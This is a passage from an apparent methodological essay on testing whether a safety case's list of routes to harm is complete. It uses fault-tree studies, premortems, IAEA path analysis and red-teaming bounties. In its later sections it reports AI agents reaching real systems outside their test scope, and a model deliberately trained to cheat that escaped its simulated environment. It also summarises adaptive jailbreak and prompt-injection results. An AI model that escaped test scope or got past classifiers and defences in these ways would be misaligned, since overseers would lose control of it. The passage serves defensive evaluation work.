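1. The organiser picks people who see different parts of the system, such as a clerk, the administrator of the directory, a fraud investigator and an engineer who builds agents. All of them receive the scope, but nobody sees the team's existing list.
2. Each person writes a list alone, in answer to a question about a loss that has already happened: "The company has paid £40,000 to the wrong account, and the agent was involved. How did it happen?"
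3. The organiser pools the lists, merges duplicates and records who proposed each route, including any that several people thought of separately.
4. Everyone receives the pooled list, sorted by type of wrongful payment, and answers a second question about the rows that are empty or nearly so.
5. The organiser keeps every route that the group rejects, with the reason and the name of the person who gave it.

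A reviewer can see from the names whether every route through the directory came from the clerk. If so, the list would have lacked all of those routes without her, and the reviewer can ask which other jobs were not represented on the panel.

For the second round, the organiser can borrow prompts from Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, who collected ways in which experts had overlooked paths to disaster. Four of these suit the payment example:

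- People misread the system. Operators at Three Mile Island, a US nuclear plant, repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems. Could a clerk mistake one of the agent's messages for an instruction to pay?
- The failure of one part disables another. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. What else depends on the supplier directory?
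- A safeguard changes how people behave. Dams and levees encouraged building on flood plains, so average yearly losses rose although floods became rarer. Will clerks check less carefully once they hear that the agent can't pay anyone?
- One event defeats several safeguards. At Browns Ferry, another US nuclear plant, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because nobody had kept their cables apart. If the clerk telephones suppliers to confirm new bank details, does she take the number from the directory that the agent can edit?

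The last question turns up a new route, in which the agent changes the telephone number along with the account number.

### How little people allow for a missing branch

The organiser withholds the team's list in the first round because a list affects what people think of. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested this with a fault tree for a car that will not start. The tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 delays each branch caused. One group saw the full tree, and two saw trees with three branches removed. According to Slovic and colleagues, the researchers told every group in the instructions that the named branches probably did not cover all the possibilities.

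If the students had allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved those branches' shares into "all other problems". The last row of the table gives the figure this would have produced.

| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | First shortened tree (29 people) | Second shortened tree (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
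| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "All other problems" with full allowance for the removed branches | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

With the first shortened tree, the probability people gave to "all other problems" should have grown sixfold, but it did not quite double. They gave most of the missing probability to the branches still shown. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. A short list can therefore make both the unlisted share and the whole danger look small.

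The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree and gave "all other problems" 6.0 per cent. Sixteen saw the first shortened tree and gave that category 21.5 per cent, when fully allowing for the missing branches would have produced 44.1. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 16 of the 38 missing percentage points into "all other problems", while the students who saw the same tree moved about 6 of 39. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, although they still did not adjust enough. The groups of mechanics were small, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

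The experiment shows that people's estimates depend heavily on which branches of the tree they see, even after a warning that the tree is incomplete. It does not show how often real cars fail for each reason, because the "correct" figures come from the estimates of people who saw the full tree, and those people may have been wrong about cars.

This makes estimates for catch-all categories unreliable. If a developer's experts look at a list of eight routes and put 5 per cent against "any other route", the figure may be that low mostly because the eight routes were in front of them. In the three comparisons above, the figure for "all other problems" was between about 30 and 49 per cent of what it should have been. A reviewer can't correct the developer's 5 per cent by doubling or tripling it, because the size of the error depends on how much is missing from the list, which is what the reviewer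 wants to know.

### Three explanations and what each would change

The original explanation is availability, the tendency to judge something as likely when examples come to mind easily. Printed branches come to mind more easily than missing ones. Slovic and colleagues describe the same habit outside the laboratory, among people living on flood plains who treated the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen. In another study, participants judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many people. Their estimates closely tracked how many deaths of each kind newspapers reported. A panel of AI experts who have all read the same incident reports may have a similar problem.

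Hirt and Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, proposed that people may remember the missing causes but assign them to the remaining branches. For example, a car with a flat battery fails to turn over, so someone who sees no battery branch could reasonably count a flat battery as a fault in the starting system. On this view, some of the missing probability has moved to another branch.

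Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared these two explanations, availability and ambiguity, with a third, credibility, in which readers trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important branches. To separate the explanations, they varied the credibility of the story behind the tree and had people generate causes in a separate task.

The averages from 1978 allow a rough check of the first two explanations. If people simply forget the missing branches and share out the total among the rest, the remaining branches should all grow in about the same proportion. They did in the first shortened tree, where each grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6. In the second, the ignition system grew by a factor of 2.4 and mischief by only 1.4, which looks more like refiling. The mechanics' estimates also grew unevenly, by a factor of 2.4 for the fuel system and hardly at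 all for the battery. The groups were small enough that these differences could be chance, and more than one of the explanations could be right.

Each explanation suggests a different precaution. If availability is the cause, people should write their own lists before they see anyone else's. If ambiguity is the cause, the organiser should define each row tightly enough that two people would put the same route in the same row. If credibility is the cause, it would help to present the list as a rough draft with no named author.

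Refiling a route under the wrong row can leave it open. Suppose a panel member thinks of the changed bank details and files them under "false invoice" because an invoice is involved. The team has marked that row as needing the agent's finance login, so it treats the row as closed once the login is gone. The changed bank details work without the login, so the company still loses the money even though the panel knew about the route.

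### What an expert's assurance is worth

After two rounds, somebody will want to ask the panel whether the list is complete. *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (Strigini, 1996), which reviews psychological research for engineers who must judge whether a product is safe, gives reasons to be careful with the answer. In his account, experts are fairly reliable at finding familiar kinds of error because they have learned to notice the cues, but omissions are harder to find. An expert who judges a fault tree complete is probably comparing it with complete and incomplete trees for similar systems, and with the omissions that were typical of those, so an unfamiliar kind of omission provides no cue.

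According to Strigini, acquiring this sort of judgement requires a large and fair sample of similar problems, feedback on which answers were right, and evidence that bears on the answer. A fraud investigator who has seen hundreds of cases through to the end may meet these conditions for wrongful payments. Nobody meets them for catastrophes caused by AI systems, because there are no closed cases to learn from. People who study such risks can still know a great deal that helps them propose routes, but they have had no chance to find out how often the lists they thought were complete actually were.

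He also argues that it is more reasonable to trust an expert who says a system will fall short of a very demanding standard than one who says it will meet it, since the first has probably seen such failures. Likewise, it is more reasonable to trust an expert who says a list is incomplete than one who says it is complete. If the clerk says that the directory is missing from the list, anyone can check whether she is right, but if she says that nothing is missing, they can check only her experience.

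An expert's stated confidence that a list is complete helps the reviewer little. In one study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 1,000 to 1, they were right 81 per cent of the time, and at 1,000,000 to 1 they were right 90 per cent of the time. Experts also overestimate their precision. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed, and each gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing the answer. None of the ranges contained it. So an expert who is "99 per cent sure" that a list is complete is mainly reporting that they can't think of any more routes.

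### Separate lists and imagined failures

The procedure has people write down their ideas alone before they pool them. In *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, Diehl and Stroebe (1987) compared groups that brainstormed together with "nominal" groups, in which the same number of people worked separately and the researchers combined their ideas and removed duplicates. The nominal groups produced more ideas, in some comparisons about twice as many.

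Diehl and Stroebe tested several explanations for why people produce fewer ideas in groups than alone, including that they hold back for fear of criticism or leave the work to others. Turn-taking had the largest effect. Only one person can speak at a time, and the others may forget or drop their ideas while they wait. When people sat in separate rooms but still had to wait their turn, they produced roughly as few ideas as an ordinary group. The problem is therefore fairly easy to avoid by having people write instead of talk.

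The question in step 2 treats the loss as a fact, a technique often called a premortem. The study usually cited in support is *Back to the Future* by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). They asked people to explain events that were either past or future, and either certain or only possible. Whether the event was past or future made little difference, but when people took it as certain, their explanations were longer and a greater share of their reasons described specific incidents. If this carries over to lists of routes, "the money has gone" is a better prompt than "imagine next year".

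These experiments examined the explanations that people gave, and had no list of true causes to check them against. They therefore did not measure whether people correctly identified the reasons for future outcomes, although Klein (2007), whose article *Performing a Project Premortem* helped to make the method popular, described the research as showing a 30 per cent improvement in that ability.

The brainstorming experiments have a similar limit. Diehl and Stroebe counted ideas and had raters judge their quality, but they did not test whether participants found a particular missing idea. This matters a lot for a necessity claim. If a premortem expands the list from three routes to twelve, and all nine new ones misuse the agent's finance login, the claim that every route needs the login looks better supported even though it is still false. The number of new routes that avoid the shared component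 is more informative than the total number of new routes, so the second-round question should be "How could this have happened if the agent had never logged in to the finance system?"

To test whether a premortem finds missing routes, researchers would need an answer key, as in the STRIDE study of master's students. They could take a system whose failures are well documented, hide some of those failures from the panel, and count how many the panel identifies. That would measure recall, the relevant measure here, and let an organisation compare methods on systems like its own.

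### A published method that nobody expected

Experts sometimes leave out routes they know about because they have stopped taking them seriously. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons programme, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) went to look for one. A uranium bomb needs enriched uranium, which contains a much higher proportion of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does. Western specialists were mainly watching for enrichment by gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed. The inspectors found that Iraq had put its largest effort into another enrichment method, electromagnetic separation.

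The machine for this, called a calutron, sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter atoms follow a tighter curve, so collectors can catch the two kinds in different places. During the Second World War, the United States used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. It stopped enriching uranium this way soon afterwards because calutrons needed enormous amounts of electricity and labour, and other methods were cheaper. Much of the technical information was later published. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying calutron parts away from an Iraqi site while guards fired warning shots, and in July Iraq admitted to the programme.

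Any specialist in enrichment could have named the calutron if somebody had asked for every method ever used. But specialists had learned to think of it as obsolete, and a country that can buy whatever equipment it likes has little reason to choose one. Iraq didn't have that freedom, because exporting countries restricted the sale of centrifuge parts. It could make much of what a calutron needs at home or buy it as ordinary industrial equipment, so the controls on centrifuges, the better method, helped make calutrons attractive. Strigini expects experts to err in this way, by applying a well-learned rule to a situation that it doesn't fit.

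The IAEA's boundary also had a gap. Before the war, the agency regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. Its main task was checking declared material, and it had no routine way to look for enrichment at sites Iraq had never mentioned.

In the 1990s the IAEA built what it calls the physical model, a catalogue of the known processes for turning uranium ore or other source material into material for a weapon. For each process, the catalogue describes the equipment, materials, by-products and other signs that an inspector might notice, and grades how strongly each sign points to that process. It covers old methods as well as modern ones, so an old method such as the calutron is listed even if an analyst forgets it or doesn't think it worth mentioning.

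The IAEA then uses acquisition path analysis to apply this knowledge to one country at a time. The analyst considers what material, facilities and expertise the country has, works out the technically plausible paths to weapons material, and estimates how long each step would take. The results help the IAEA decide what inspectors should look for. The analyst assesses what the country could do and does not judge its intentions.

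The word "plausible" still leaves room for some of the judgement that failed in 1991. An analyst could still dismiss calutrons as too wasteful for a country like Iraq, but would now have to dismiss a named entry, and a colleague could ask why. This is why step 5 keeps rejected routes. A rejection often depends on a condition, such as "nobody would do this while centrifuges are available", and somebody should review it when the condition changes. When a developer blocks the easiest route to a harm, it changes the condition under which its experts dismissed the harder routes.

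The physical model can be complete only relative to what its contributors know. It cannot contain a process that nobody has invented, or one that its inventor has kept secret. A full catalogue also doesn't guarantee that inspectors will find anything. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been an undeclared nuclear reactor. Reactors were in the catalogue, but the inspectors had not known about the building.

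Unlike most AI cases, the nuclear case also rests on physics. Every known design for a nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium for physical reasons, so the IAEA can miss a way of producing the material and still be right that the material is necessary. The finance team's claim about the agent's login had no such support, because the login was only something that three routes happened to share.

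### Experts and language models on AI risk

Ziosi and colleagues report that established methods of hazard analysis have been used comparatively little on frontier AI. They point to recent attempts to change this. In 2025, for example, Wisakanto and colleagues adapted methods that nuclear power and aviation use to identify risks systematically. In much of the recent elicitation, however, researchers ask experts for numbers on routes that have already been listed.

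In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot study in which experts looked at AI systems' results on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and estimated probabilities in a risk scenario. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They broke the attacks into steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used. Human experts then estimated how much AI would help attackers. They did this through a Delphi study, in which people answer separately, see the group's answers and revise their own. Language models playing the part of experts also gave estimates.

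This work makes the estimates much easier to inspect, and the Delphi format keeps people from simply following the most confident voice. But the experts are much like the mechanics with the printed tree. Their estimates can show which of the nine attacks are more dangerous, but reveal little about any attack outside the nine. ATT&CK, like the IAEA's catalogue, can remind an analyst of an unfashionable technique but not of one that nobody has yet seen. A simple addition would be to ask each expert to write down the attacks that worry them most before seeing any scenario, and then to publish the ones that fit none of the nine models.

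Language models are an obvious source of further candidates. They are cheap to use, their training data covers a great many frauds and accidents, and fatigue doesn't affect their answers in the second round. A current model given a description of the payment system would very likely suggest changed bank details, because so much has been written about that fraud. It is less likely to account for the fact that this company's clerks copy account numbers from a directory the agent can edit, unless somebody includes that in the description.

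Two studies from 2025 suggest caution about treating lists from several language models as the work of independent experts. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues) compared many models and found that they often gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Asked for a metaphor about time, they mostly wrote that it was a river or a weaver. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues) looked at questions with right answers. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so newer models will not necessarily be more independent.

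Neither study asked for lists of threats, and models that tend to use the same metaphor might still omit different attacks. The completeness of a combined list depends heavily on how much the models' omissions overlap. Suppose three models each miss 30 per cent of the routes to some harm. If their omissions are independent, the combined list will miss less than 3 per cent of the routes on average (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027), but if their omissions are identical, it will still miss 30 per cent.

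An organisation can test on its own systems whether models tend to miss the same routes. It chooses an old system whose failures it knows from private records, so that the models cannot have read about them. It then asks several models for routes and counts the failures that every model missed. If the count is far higher than it would be if the models' misses were independent, using more models will help little. Giving the models different information may help more. For example, one could get the directory's access permissions, another the clerks' written procedures, and a third the company's past payment errors. The people on the panel should finish their own first lists before they see any model's output, because a long, fluent list is likely to affect them as the printed fault tree affected the mechanics.

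## Setting capable adversaries to search for new routes

A red team tries routes on the real system or a close copy, whereas an expert can name a route without knowing whether it works. People who get stuck while attacking a real system also notice things they would not think of by reasoning alone. Suppose the finance team had given a former fraudster a test copy of the company's systems and a week to make the company pay £10,000 it didn't owe. On the first morning, she would have found that the agent's finance login was closed and started to look at what else the agent could change. She would probably have found the supplier directory soon afterwards.

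Much red-teaming of AI systems only checks whether a safeguard stops attacks that people have already thought of. Organisations also use the term for searches for new routes, so a reviewer who sees "red-teaming" in a safety case needs to ask whether anybody looked for new ones.

### Testing known routes and searching for new ones

To test its known routes, the finance team would try all three with the agent's login withdrawn. Every attempt would fail, even if the team repeated it a thousand times. These tests would give the team a very good estimate of b, the fraction of attempts that the block stops, but no information about u, the unlisted share.

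Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 0DIN, a company that runs a bounty programme for weaknesses in AI systems, tested jailbreaks it already knew against successive Claude models. It found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, though testing on Fable 5 ended early. Hall reads this as real progress, and it probably is, at least against old jailbreaks. But a developer can train a model to resist the jailbreaks in circulation, so the count could fall to zero while new ones remained easy to find.

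The two kinds of test can give very different results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. (A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider hides in material an AI system reads, such as the fraudster's invoice in the table of scopes.) Researchers had typically tested such defences on fixed collections of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack software not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead let the attackers adjust to each defence and gave them plenty of computing power. The attacks came from several kinds of automated search and from an online competition with more than 500 participants.

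Most of the 12 defences failed against more than 90 per cent of the adapted attacks, although the originally reported attack success rates were close to zero for most of them. Two defences that let through only about 1 per cent of a standard set of attacks let through more than 95 per cent of the adapted ones. For a third defence, the share rose from 2 per cent to 96 per cent. One of the detectors, which are programs that screen text for signs of an attack, did somewhat better than the other detectors but still failed 71 per cent of the time.

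Nasr and colleagues broke the defences by carefully adapting existing types of attack, so the original tests had missed close relatives of attacks already on the list. For each defence, they chose the attack they expected to work best. Their percentages therefore show that somebody can break a defence, which is what matters for a necessity claim, but they don't measure how often the defence would fail in ordinary use.

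Nasr and colleagues add that no test of this kind can prove a defence robust. The best evidence testers can provide is that they tried as hard as possible to break it and failed. The strength of that evidence depends on how they searched, which the organiser mostly decides before the search begins.

### What to settle before the search starts

The brief can specify a task or only a harm. If the task is "Get into the finance system from the agent's account", each attempt clearly succeeds or fails, so the organiser can easily judge it and compare teams. But a team that keeps to this brief won't report a route through the supplier directory. "Make the company pay £10,000 it does not owe" leaves the means open, but somebody has to read every report and decide whether it describes a real loss. To test a necessity claim, the organiser can specify the harm and forbid the shared component, for example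 by asking teams to make the company pay without the agent ever logging in to the finance system. Any success then refutes the claim, and teams spend no time on routes the company has already blocked.

The organiser also decides how much to tell the team. One of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested relies on attackers not knowing a detail of how it works. Their automated search beat it 76 per cent of the time without knowledge of the design and 95 per cent with full knowledge. They recommend telling human red-teamers about every defence in the system. This seems right for completeness, because a real attacker may have a year to learn what the company can explain in an afternoon, and a well-informed team's failure to find a new route is stronger evidence that none is missing than a failure by people who were guessing. But a team that receives the designers' diagram may also repeat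 its omissions. If the supplier directory is not on the diagram, the team may not look for it. An organiser with the budget for two teams could give one the documents and the other only the agent's own permissions.

The time each person spends matters as well as the total. Forty people who each spend an hour on the payment system will mostly try the same obvious things, while one person with forty hours finishes those on the first day and has the rest of the week for the directory, the clerk's habits and the invoices. But a large group brings more variety and may include someone who has seen this fraud before, so the best mix depends on whether the organiser thinks the missing route is obscure or merely laborious to find.

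Payment affects which routes red-teamers report. If the company pays for every success, a sensible red-teamer finds one weak point and uses it repeatedly. If it pays only for routes that nobody has reported before, she has a reason to look for others, but also to present one route as several. The company therefore needs a written rule for when two routes count as the same. One possible rule is that they differ if no single fix would close both.

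Severity scales are a poor basis for paying people to find new routes. Anthropic has published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, alongside a standing programme for reporting them in Claude Fable 5. It rates jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task they work on, how much effort they take to use and how easy they are to find. This is a reasonable way to decide what to repair first, but a clumsy, narrow route that avoids the shared component would score low. A company testing a necessity claim should pay well for such a route.

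If there are two teams, they should have different backgrounds and work separately until both have finished, for the same reasons as the members of an expert panel. Someone other than the developer should judge the results, or at least the doubtful ones, because the developer would like the teams to have few successes and there is usually room to argue about whether a report counts as one.

Finally, the organiser should write down in advance when the search will end. Otherwise they may be tempted to stop after two weeks without a new route and announce that nobody found anything, or to extend a search that has gone badly until the average looks better. A fixed number of hours is the simplest rule and the easiest to check afterwards, but the time may run out while new routes are still coming in. Stopping only after a set number of hours without a new route fits the purpose better but makes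 the cost hard to predict.

The company could combine the two. It might plan for 400 hours of searching, bar searchers from reusing a route once somebody has reported it, and continue until 150 hours pass without a new one. If the money runs out first, the company has to state in its report that new routes were still appearing. A change to the system should restart the count of hours, because the earlier search covered the old system.

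### How much effort lay behind a result of nothing found

Anthropic's tests of the classifiers it uses to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are unusually informative about how adversaries search for new routes, because the company published the effort spent as well as the results. In each test, the testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that gets detailed answers to all or nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. Anthropic concentrates on these because somebody without training would need reliable help with many steps.

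*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first bounty, which ran for about two months. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part. The company explained the design of the defences to them, gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. For most of the programme, participants could submit once, learn which of their answers had passed, and try again.

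Participants sent in 113 reports in more than 3,000 hours, and none answered all ten questions. The organisers did much of what one would want, including telling participants about the defences. But the result is weaker than it sounds, because the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues add that the participants were only a subset of possible adversaries, and that because an answer with half the detail was enough to earn the money, they had little reason to look for anything stronger.

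One report seemed at first to be a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a fault in how Anthropic had deployed the system, which let some text reach the user after a classifier had flagged it. Anthropic reasonably did not count this as a defeat for the classifiers. It was still a way to get forbidden text out of the guarded system, and arguably the most useful discovery of the exercise for someone listing routes.

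The public challenge came next, from 3 to 10 February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic called borderline.

If the participants spread their hours evenly, they had put in about 2,600 hours before anyone succeeded. If Anthropic had planned a five-day challenge, it could truthfully have announced that 2,600 hours of public attack had produced no success. It had set the dates in advance and kept to them, so the result is an example of a stopping rule that worked.

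The reason for the difference between the two exercises is less clear. The questions were not the same, and the public version was probably the more permissive one that Anthropic had built in the meantime. Participants could also use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, which real attackers could not do. On the third day Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, and it eventually paid out $55,000. Any of these factors or persistence could have helped.

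Anthropic then raised the top reward to $25,000 in a bounty on updated classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the attacks that red-teamers found against classifiers guarding that model and against three later designs. An attack counts as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The last column counts the attacks that drew answers to all eight at that standard.

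| Classifiers tested | Attempts | High-risk finds | High-risk finds per 100,000 attempts | Answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The bounty in the third row found no universal jailbreaks, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find some for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. More than half a million attempts in the bounty had missed routes that existed, so its power to find this kind of route was lower than its size suggested.

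The final version has no such footnote. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes it as substantially more robust and stresses that nobody has yet found a universal jailbreak, after more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. But this version received the fewest attempts, 198,000. At the earlier generation's rate, that many attempts would have produced only about one universal jailbreak on average, so finding none is weak evidence of improvement. The single high-risk find is not much stronger evidence, because at the rate of the system in the third row, the same number of attempts would have produced fewer than two. The final version may well be the best of the four, but showing that would require attacking it for longer. Statisticians can use such counts to estimate what remains to be found.

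The total hours also look less impressive per person. The low and central estimates for the invited bounty are 16 and 26 hours per active participant, and the public challenge averaged 11. The four universal jailbreaks against the earlier generation took 27 hours on average, according to the people who found them. These are different systems, and a few very dedicated people worked much longer than average, but many participants probably gave up before the point where success becomes common.

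A null result also depends on what counts as success. When the first results came out, the programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues report that nine submissions did answer more than six of the ten questions at half detail. In June 2026, a jailbreak led the US government to order the suspension of access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Mythos, and classed this one as potentially "narrow, non-universal". A finding of "no universal jailbreak" can therefore be true even when someone has found a jailbreak serious enough for a government to act on.

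The bounties had a more basic limit as evidence that every route had been listed. They all tested one step, getting a guarded model to answer, and Anthropic's list of eight variants already included jailbreaks. Participants could find new ways to take that step, but the brief did not include looking for routes that avoided the classifiers altogether. No participant in the later bounties could have discovered the contractors' unscreened channel by attacking the guarded model. An open brief that included the contractors' platforms would have given participants a chance to find it.

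### AI systems as searchers

A company that can't afford 3,000 hours of skilled people's time may be able to afford 3,000 runs of an AI agent. In the autumn of 2025, the agents were still worse than people at this kind of search. On a selected set of cases in Nasr and colleagues' study, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human competitors, taken together, succeeded every time. But that comparison is between one search method and the combined efforts of hundreds of people, and the models have improved a great deal since.

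This has been most visible in software security. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for carefully checking their own code for security flaws. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. Additional tests add very little if they all exercise the line in similar ways, and the same is true of additional years of review by people with similar training and habits.

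The model's own developer reported these finds, and software flaws are easier to test for than most threats. An agent that suspects a flaw in a program can run the program thousands of times a day to see whether it fails. It can't test whether a clerk will copy a false account number from a directory unless somebody builds a realistic imitation of the clerk. AI searchers should therefore do best on the technical parts of a system and worst on the parts that depend on how people behave, which is where the finance team's missing route was.

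Agents also find routes when nobody has asked them to. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had reached real systems outside the tests' scope, by routes the test designers had not planned for. In OpenAI's case, the agents had used a previously unknown vulnerability.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) observes that when a task is impossible or its target is offline, agents often look for another way to complete it. This behaviour makes it hard to keep d, the fraction of stopped attempts that then succeed by an unlisted route, near zero. To make use of this tendency, Anthropic now asks outside testers to tell the model, before a risky test begins, to look for ways out of the test environment and to stop and report if it finds one. The search should take place under close human supervision and without internet access.

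Anthropic advises testers to make this search long, because a single evaluation may involve thousands of runs. The search should include at least as many runs as the evaluation it is meant to cover. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out on each run, ten trial runs will almost certainly miss it, but a thousand real runs have about a 63 per cent chance of hitting it at least once.

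A well-behaved model may be bad at finding the routes that a badly behaved one would take. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 training environments that rewarded cheating, then put it in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated third-party systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations, so a company that had tested only its released models would have seen few of those routes. Training a model to misbehave carries its own risks, and Anthropic had another model imitate all the outside systems so that nothing real was within reach.

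If a model might hide what it can do, its list of routes is suspect because it could leave out the ones it would use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts such concealment among the features that set AI apart from older industries. An organiser can reduce the problem by using a different developer's model as the searcher, although models from different companies may omit some of the same routes.

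Outside teams may also have weaker tools than the developer. Anthropic expects Fable 5's classifiers to block much security work, including penetration testing, red-teaming and the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, until it can better restrict access to people it trusts. This is sensible, because attackers would want the same help. But until then, an independent reviewer who relies on the public version will get less help with the search than the company whose claim is under review.

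### Routes that a red team is unlikely to reach

A red team's failure to find a new route is evidence about adversaries of roughly its own ability at the time of the search. Clymer and colleagues' inability argument requires a red team that can compete with real users and AI systems, and a team that meets this condition today may not meet it when a stronger model comes out. A safety case that relies on a search should therefore give the date of the search, the tools the searchers had, and the planned date for repeating the search.

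Searchers who find an easy route have little reason to look for harder ones. Sharma and colleagues noticed that the best reports in their bounty mostly exploited the way Anthropic graded answers, rather than getting past the classifiers, and they concluded that attackers go for the weakest part of a system. This is realistic, since a real attacker also needs only one route, but it produces a short list, and the harder routes stay unexplored until somebody closes the easy one. Barring a route once somebody has reported it, as in the combined stopping rule above, addresses this with fairly little effort.

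Some routes are too dangerous to test by carrying them out. Anthropic could not build a weapon to check whether a model's answers would help someone make one, so it scored the answers against lists of points that an unguarded model's answer would contain. Sharma and colleagues admit that this scoring did not reliably distinguish harmless knowledge from instructions somebody could act on. Long answers could also score points because of their length. The bounties therefore measured success at producing text with the right content, which is only an indirect measure of harm.

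Other routes take too long to test in full. The bank-details fraud needs weeks to pass between the agent's edit and the clerk's payment, and a plan that depends on a contractor earning people's trust could take a year. A company can have people walk through such a route on paper, or test each step separately in a copy of the system and assume the steps would work in sequence. Either is better than leaving the route out. But people working on paper tend to assume that the clerk follows her instructions, and separate tests will miss whatever happens between the steps, such as a supplier phoning to ask about a missing payment. The list should mark the routes that nobody has actually tried, so that a reviewer does not think someone tried them and found them closed.

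### What developers have promised to do

Frontier AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they will find and manage catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues rated the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

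One group of Stelling and colleagues' criteria covers the identification of unknown risks, which they equate with open-ended red-teaming. Most of the companies scored close to zero on it. Their frameworks tend to name a few categories in advance, such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, without setting out a process for detecting other threats. The median score for risk identification as a whole was 16 per cent. A company that matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion would reach 47 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for governance, where companies can copy arrangements long established in other industries.

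The ratings measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it has promised. Anthropic's bounties show that a developer can spend heavily on red-teaming, though on fixed briefs. Some companies may also search for unknown risks without saying so. But an outsider cannot count on work that a company never committed to, since the company can drop it without breaking a promise.

The law may even discourage firmer promises. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A developer takes on much more legal risk by promising 1,000 hours of open-ended search before every release, which a regulator can check, than by promising to "consider" further testing "as appropriate".

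## Estimating how many routes remain unfound

When a search ends, the organiser knows which routes people found, who found each one and how often. Statisticians can use these counts to estimate how many routes the search missed. Ecologists have long made such estimates for animals and plants, and software testers have borrowed their methods. All of these estimates assume that the unfound routes resemble the found ones in some way, but searches miss some routes because they are harder to find.

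### Two teams and their overlap

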